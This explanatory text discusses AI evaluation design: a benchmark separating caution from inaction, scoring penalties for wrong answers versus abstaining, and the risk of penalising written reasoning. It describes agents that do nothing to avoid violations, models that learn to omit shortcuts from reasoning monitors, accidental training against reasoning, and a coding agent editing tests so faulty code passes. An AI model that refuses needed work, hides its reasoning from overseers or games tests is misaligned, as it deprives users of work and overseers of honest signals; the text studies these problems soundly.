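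*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) separates caution from inaction by giving each task two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether a manager has approved a payment. The agent chooses one of three scripts (check and then act, act at once, or do nothing), and the benchmark replays it in both versions. An agent that pays at once succeeds if the manager has approved the payment and breaks the rule otherwise, while one that does nothing never breaks the rule but never completes the task. The benchmark reports violations and safe completions in the risky version, and successes in the harmless one. Bulat and colleagues used the same idea when they tested cars at both passable and blocked gaps.

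### What a wrong answer should cost

A question-answering model faces a similar choice between answering and saying that it doesn't know. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

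They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores zero. The expression is positive exactly when p/(1 − p) is greater than t/(1 − t), that is, when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues list 2 points for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. The threshold is an indifference point like the ones for driving and staying parked, except that here the designer chooses the acceptable risk first and calculates the penalty from it.

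This deduction applies only to the final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer through faulty steps loses no points.

The effect can be large. The best model of Uesato and colleagues gave a wrong answer to 12.7% of problems. When it could abstain on 30% of them, only 2.7% of its remaining answers were wrong. Scored out of 100, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Plain accuracy | With a penalty of 3 |
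|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 87.3% | 12.7% | 87 | 49 |
| Abstains on 30% | 68.1% | 1.9% | 68 | 62 |

Plain accuracy puts the first version far ahead, and the penalty reverses the order.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. Otherwise the right level of caution is unclear, and no single model can be best under every hidden penalty. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. They think a separate test for hallucination would have little influence next to the popular rankings. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider that impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. Their rule also deducts the same amount for every error, whether the model gets a date wrong by one day or invents a drug dose.

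The threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% sure of its answers but only 60% of them are right, it will answer under the 75% rule and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

Models still differ greatly in their hallucination rates. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports October 2026 measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on its overall index, but their hallucination rates were 15% and 54%, respectively.

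### Penalties on written reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. Suppose a developer deducts points whenever this reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as copying an answer instead of working it out. The model can avoid the deduction by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and training favours both equally. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would conclude in either case that the penalty was working. A penalty acts only on what is detected, so the same problem arises when a car's path is checked for zigzagging only after a controller has smoothed it.

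Google tries to avoid this kind of training. In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company states that it avoids training directly against its monitoring systems or using their outputs as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring the written reasoning. But a developer can train on the reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward function and went unnoticed through the training of several models.

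This is awkward for process supervision, which also rewards and penalises what a model writes. A student in a mathematics lesson needs the written steps to be right. An agent's reasoning is closer to working notes, and it is useful to developers only as long as scoring gives the model no reason to tidy it up. It is therefore safer to deduct points for an agent's actions. If a coding agent edits a test so that its faulty program passes, comparing the test file before and after will reveal the change, whatever the agent wrote about it. However, this check covers only the files that somebody thought to compare.
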